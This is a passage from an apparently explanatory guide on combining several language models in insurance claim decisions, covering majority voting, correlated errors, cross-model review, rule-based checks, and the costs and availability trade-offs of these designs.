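The insurer can settle most disagreements without involving staff by adding a third model, C. All three models assess the claim separately, and the software accepts any answer that at least two of them give.

Three models answering a yes-or-no question always produce a majority, but if asked for an amount, they can give three different answers. When there is no majority, the system described in *LLM-supported document separation for printed reviews from zbMATH Open* (2026) uses the answer of the model with the best test results, while the e-commerce system relies on the models' confidence. The insurer would do better to send a three-way split to a person, because at least two of the three amounts must be wrong.

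Suppose each model is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no claims and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two models are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

Now suppose that all three models fail together on 2% of claims, perhaps because a clause is misleading. For each model's total to stay at 5%, it must be wrong on 3.06% of the other claims. If those remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong on:

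0.02 + 0.98 × (3 × 0.0306² × 0.9694 + 0.0306³) = 0.0227, or about 2.3%

The shared errors make up almost all of that total, so more voters barely help.

| | One model | Three models | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| All models fail together on 2% of claims | 5% | 2.3% | 2.0% |

The second row implies a correlation of about 0.39 between any two models' errors. This is not pessimistic, since Herambourg and colleagues measured correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 on everyday calculations.

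*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula for this effect. If *N* models are each right with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two is *ρ*, the share of models that are right has this variance:

variance = (*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

The last factor shows how much correlation reduces the benefit of using several models. By this measure, *N* correlated models are equivalent to only *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three models are equivalent to 1.5 independent models, five are equivalent to 1.7, and no number of models is equivalent to more than 2.

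*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate that remains with an unlimited number of voters. It assumes that each model has a score for each question, made up of a part common to all the models and a part of its own, and that the model errs when its score falls below a threshold. With enough voters the individual parts cancel out, and only the common part decides the vote. If each model's error rate is *e*, the vote's error rate can't fall below:

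error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*) / √*ρ*)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *ρ* is the correlation between the models' scores, not between their errors. With *e* = 5% and *ρ* = 0.5, the floor is 1%. With *ρ* = 1, it is 5%, the error rate of a single model.

### Voting among programs

Long before language models, engineers using a method called N-version programming hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defense program, then ran all the versions on a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

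*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. The agents made 69 attempts at the program, using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a screening test of 200 inputs. The researchers then tested these 48 programs on a million inputs, both individually and in every possible group of three, with each group voting on the answer.

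| | Single programs | Votes of three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of failures | 387 | 131 |
| Median number of failures | 0 | 0 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |

Voting cut the mean by two-thirds, but one very bad program accounts for much of that reduction. Its 10,469 failures were 56% of all failures by single programs, and without it the mean would have been 173. A program that fails that often has about a 12% chance of passing a 200-input screening and almost no chance of passing one with 1,000 inputs. Better screening would therefore have achieved much of the improvement without voting.

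Voting could not remove the mistakes that many programs shared. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written by different agents in different languages made this mistake and failed on exactly the same inputs.

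*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers a wider range of tasks, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A group of programs passes a test if most of its members pass, and solves a problem only if it passes every test. On average, single programs solved 88% of the problems, groups of three solved 90%, and groups of five solved 91%.

The study also compares that gain with the gain expected if the programs had failed independently:

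effectiveness = actual gain / gain expected under independence

Effectiveness was 0.43 for votes of three programs and 0.44 for votes of five. If the programs had failed independently, effectiveness would have been roughly 0.95 for votes of five. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, it was only 0.27 for three and 0.24 for five. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or prompt. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.69 in votes of five.

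But even the most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, slightly below GPT-OSS alone at 0.98. The researchers did not test the largest frontier models, so these figures may not apply to them. They also discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests, about 41% of the total, so the starting score of 0.88 is higher than a user would get from unscreened programs.

### Pairing people with models

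If models tend to share mistakes, pairing a model with a person may work better than pairing it with another model. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, using programs for three small mathematical problems. The human-written programs came from an online programming site and predated language models. The others were written by 14 models.

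The researchers counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed on the same input. This measures the best a pair could do, because it assumes something always picks the right answer when the two differ. The table shows how many times more often single programs failed than pairs did.

| Problem | Average failure rate of single programs | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each |
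|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 (finding the longest run of a number sequence) | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 |
| Factovisors (testing whether one number divides a factorial) | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 |

Mixed pairs did best in both rows. In some groups of programs, the two programs in a mixed pair failed together less often than independent programs would have, because the human-written program tended to work on the inputs where the model-written one failed.

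The models did badly on the third problem, which involved listing the prime factors of factorials. Programs from commercial models had a failure rate above 20% on 98 of the 99 test inputs, perhaps because they did not follow the required output format. The largest improvements are also the least certain, because they come from groups of very reliable programs, where one remaining type of fault can dominate the result.

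This is a reason for the insurer to have a handler decide some claims before seeing A's draft. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that a handler who reads the draft and then approves it is less independent.

### Votes on medical, legal and engineering questions

Voting may work particularly well for programs, because a few bad programs can raise the average failure rate a lot. On exam questions in other fields, voting has often done no better than the best single model.

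In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models from six providers on four sets of medical questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a vote of fifteen models on legal questions, and *BioEVAL* (2026) tested votes of three, five and seven models on 359 bioengineering questions.

| Field | Best single model | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 88.3% | 88.0% with all twelve models |
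| Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% with all fifteen models |
| Bioengineering | 90.0% | 90.0% with the best three models, 91.1% with the best five or seven |

The medical vote cost 10.2 times as much as the best single model and was no more accurate. Nananukul and Kejriwal also tried every possible group of models. The best group of four reached 89.4% accuracy at 3.1 times the cost of the best single model, but they chose that group using the answers to the same questions it was scored on. A hospital choosing a group in advance should expect lower accuracy. The gain in bioengineering was four questions.

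At least one model was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, so someone who always knew which model to believe would have scored 98.4%. The vote did badly because models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and enough weak models can outvote a strong one.

The insurer should therefore compare a vote with its best model, A, alone. On yes-or-no claims, adding B and C changes A's decision only when both disagree with A. If they correct A on 15 claims but wrongly overrule it on 20, the vote makes five more mistakes than A alone. The programming results look better partly because they compare votes with the average program.

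All twelve models missed the same 107 of the 3,076 medical questions, and on 94 of these at least eight gave the same answer. Some of those answers may have been right. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the answer key, and it judged the key's answers to 65 of the 107 questions wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Only a medical expert could determine how many of the misses were really shared errors.

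Results may also be worse on tasks that don't provide a list of options. When the researchers removed the options from three of the medical question sets, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest saving money by consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain, but then the second model would never check wrong answers that the first was confident in.

### One model reviews another

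In a review, B receives the claim, the policy text and A's draft, and either approves the draft or rejects it with a reason. A rejected draft goes to a senior handler. B doesn't have to write its own answer, so a review also works for long letters and reports that software can't easily compare.

Suppose 95% of A's drafts are correct, and B rejects 60% of the wrong drafts and 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, B rejects 30 wrong ones and about 48 correct ones, and approves 20 wrong ones. Of the drafts B approves, 97.8% are correct.

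Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use this difference to measure how useful a reviewer is:

verifier gain = share of approved answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

The gain here is 2.8 percentage points. Experiments by Lu and colleagues confirmed that a system would gain about the same amount if A kept trying until B approved an answer.

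In tests of 37 openly available models on nine sets of problems, models gained least from reviewing their own answers, somewhat more from reviewing answers by related models, and most from reviewing answers by unrelated ones. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or related models. This fits the findings of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues that models grade similar models too generously. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic, where a reviewer can often retrace each step, while an interpretation of an insurance policy may have fewer steps to retrace.

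A different company's model is not always a better reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come as much from using a stronger reviewer as from using a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than the original model in a fresh session.

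This evidence is weaker than that of Lu and colleagues. It comes from one author, who excluded a run of uncertain origin and could not verify the other same-model records. Planted errors are also a poor substitute for a model's own mistakes, which it may miss in review for the same reason it made them.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a ratio that measures this problem:

coincident-failure ratio = share of the writer's own errors that the reviewer misses / share of independently planted errors that it misses

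Suppose model B checks model A's drafts and misses 20 of 50 that contain A's own errors, but only 10 of 50 in which staff have planted a mistake. The ratio of the miss rates is 0.40 / 0.20 = 2, whereas it would be 1 if the models' errors were independent. An insurer that tested B only on planted mistakes would believe that B caught 80% of A's errors, when it caught 60%. A high ratio doesn't prove that the models share a blind spot, because the planted mistakes may have been easier to spot, but the insurer should use the 60% figure in either case.

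### Checks that do not use a language model

Many claims contain facts that ordinary software can check. These checks don't rely on a language model, so they can catch errors that A, B and C all make.

| Check | What the insurer could do | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Hold any draft that blames a gradual leak if the claim form shows that the damage began less than a day before the customer found it | Misreadings that no rule covers, and wrong dates on the form |
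| Calculation | Add up the repair invoice, subtract the deductible and compare the result with the draft | A correct amount for damage the policy excludes |
| Database lookup | Confirm that the policy was active and that any past claim in the draft exists | Errors in the database, and real records that the model has misinterpreted |
| Human sample | Have an expert decide a random selection of claims without seeing the drafts | Errors in the claims outside the sample |

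The rule in the first row would have caught Tuesday's refusal even if every model had made the same mistake. But somebody had to think of that rule, probably after an earlier customer had complained.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that such checks restore independence only for the kinds of fault they cover. The checks also can't detect a mistake in the standard they apply. If the insurer has loaded last year's deductible into its system, the calculation will approve an outdated amount and reject the right one.

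A random sample is better for measuring how often the answers are wrong than for catching each wrong answer, because it leaves most claims unchecked. The insurer should draw part of the sample from claims where A and B agreed, because a senior handler who reads only the disputed claims will never see a mistake that A and B share. In the earlier example, 918 of the 1,000 pairs of answers matched, and 18 of those were wrong. An expert who decides 150 of the matching claims has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these shared mistakes.

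### Cost and delay

Suppose a model call costs 2 cents and takes five seconds, and a senior handler needs ten minutes to decide a claim. The table applies these invented figures to 1,000 claims.

| Design | Model cost | Senior staff time | Delay | Main error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | $20 | None | 5 seconds | Any error by A |
| A and B answer, a person settles disagreements | $40 | 14 hours | 5 seconds, or until a person decides | Both models give the same wrong answer |
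| Three models vote on yes-or-no claims | $60 | None | 5 seconds | Two or more models are wrong |
| B reviews A's draft | $40 | 13 hours | 10 seconds, or until a person decides | B accepts A's mistake |
| A alone, plus rules and calculations | $20 | Depends on how many drafts they stop | Just over 5 seconds | Anything they don't cover |
| A alone, plus an expert on a 5% sample | $20 | 8 hours | 5 seconds, if the expert works afterwards | Errors outside the sample |

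Staff time costs far more than model calls, so a check that often raises false alarms is expensive even if its calls are cheap. Rules and calculations cost almost nothing, so it makes sense to run them first and reserve the other designs for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

A comparison of two models has to wait for both answers. If each model independently takes more than 20 seconds on 5% of claims, the comparison takes more than 20 seconds on almost 10% of them. A vote can finish as soon as two models agree, so it is often faster.

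### Agreement reduces availability

Unlike failover, a check that needs both models reduces availability, because an outage at either provider stops it. The figures below assume that each provider is up 99.5% of the time, outages are independent, and the insurer's own software always works.

| What the insurer requires | Calculation | Availability | Time without a result per year |
|---|---|---|---|
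| An answer from one provider | 0.995 | 99.5% | 43.8 hours |
| An answer from either of two | 1 − 0.005² | 99.9975% | 13 minutes |
| Answers from both | 0.995² | 99.0% | 87 hours |
| Answers from at least two of three | 0.995³ + 3 × 0.995² × 0.005 | 99.9925% | 39 minutes |

The insurer bought B to cut its downtime, but making B a compulsory check would double that downtime. Having B review A's drafts causes the same problem, because the insurer needs A to write each draft and B to approve it.

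A third provider resolves most of this conflict. If one provider is down, the other two can still confirm each other's answers, though a person has to settle any disagreement between them. Outages that affect several providers at once would add to the 39 minutes, as they did with two providers.

Failover can also disable the check without anybody noticing. Suppose A, B and C vote, and the router has B as the backup for A. When A goes down, the router sends A's request to B, so B votes twice. If B gives the same answer both times, it wins every vote, and the error rate rises to B's 8%. If A were instead reviewing B's drafts, B would end up approving its own. The insurer should turn off failover for these requests, or have its software check the model names in the replies to confirm that different models answered.

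### When only one model is reachable

For about 1% of the year, only one of the two providers is up. The insurer has to decide beforehand whether claims should wait during that time or go ahead with a single answer.

Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, spread evenly. About 995 of them arrive when only one model is available. If it accepts that model's drafts without a second answer, and each model is the one available about half the time, roughly 65 of those drafts will be wrong, compared with about 18 if both models had been available. That adds 47 wrong drafts to the roughly 1,800 that get past the comparison each year. Making all 995 claims wait would prevent only a small share of the year's mistakes, but if they don't wait, the extra mistakes will fall on a small group of customers.

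A better rule depends on how much harm a wrong decision does and how easily the insurer can reverse it. Small payments could go ahead if they pass the rule-based checks and calculations, which run on the insurer's own computers and so still work when a model provider is down. Refusals and large payments could wait for the second model, or go to a senior handler if the customer needs a quick decision.

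The software should label every draft that only one model worked on, so the handler knows to read it more carefully. When the other provider recovers, the insurer can run those claims through that provider's model too, which would cost about $20 for 995 claims a year. If the models disagree, the claim would go to a senior handler, and the insurer may still have time to correct the decision.
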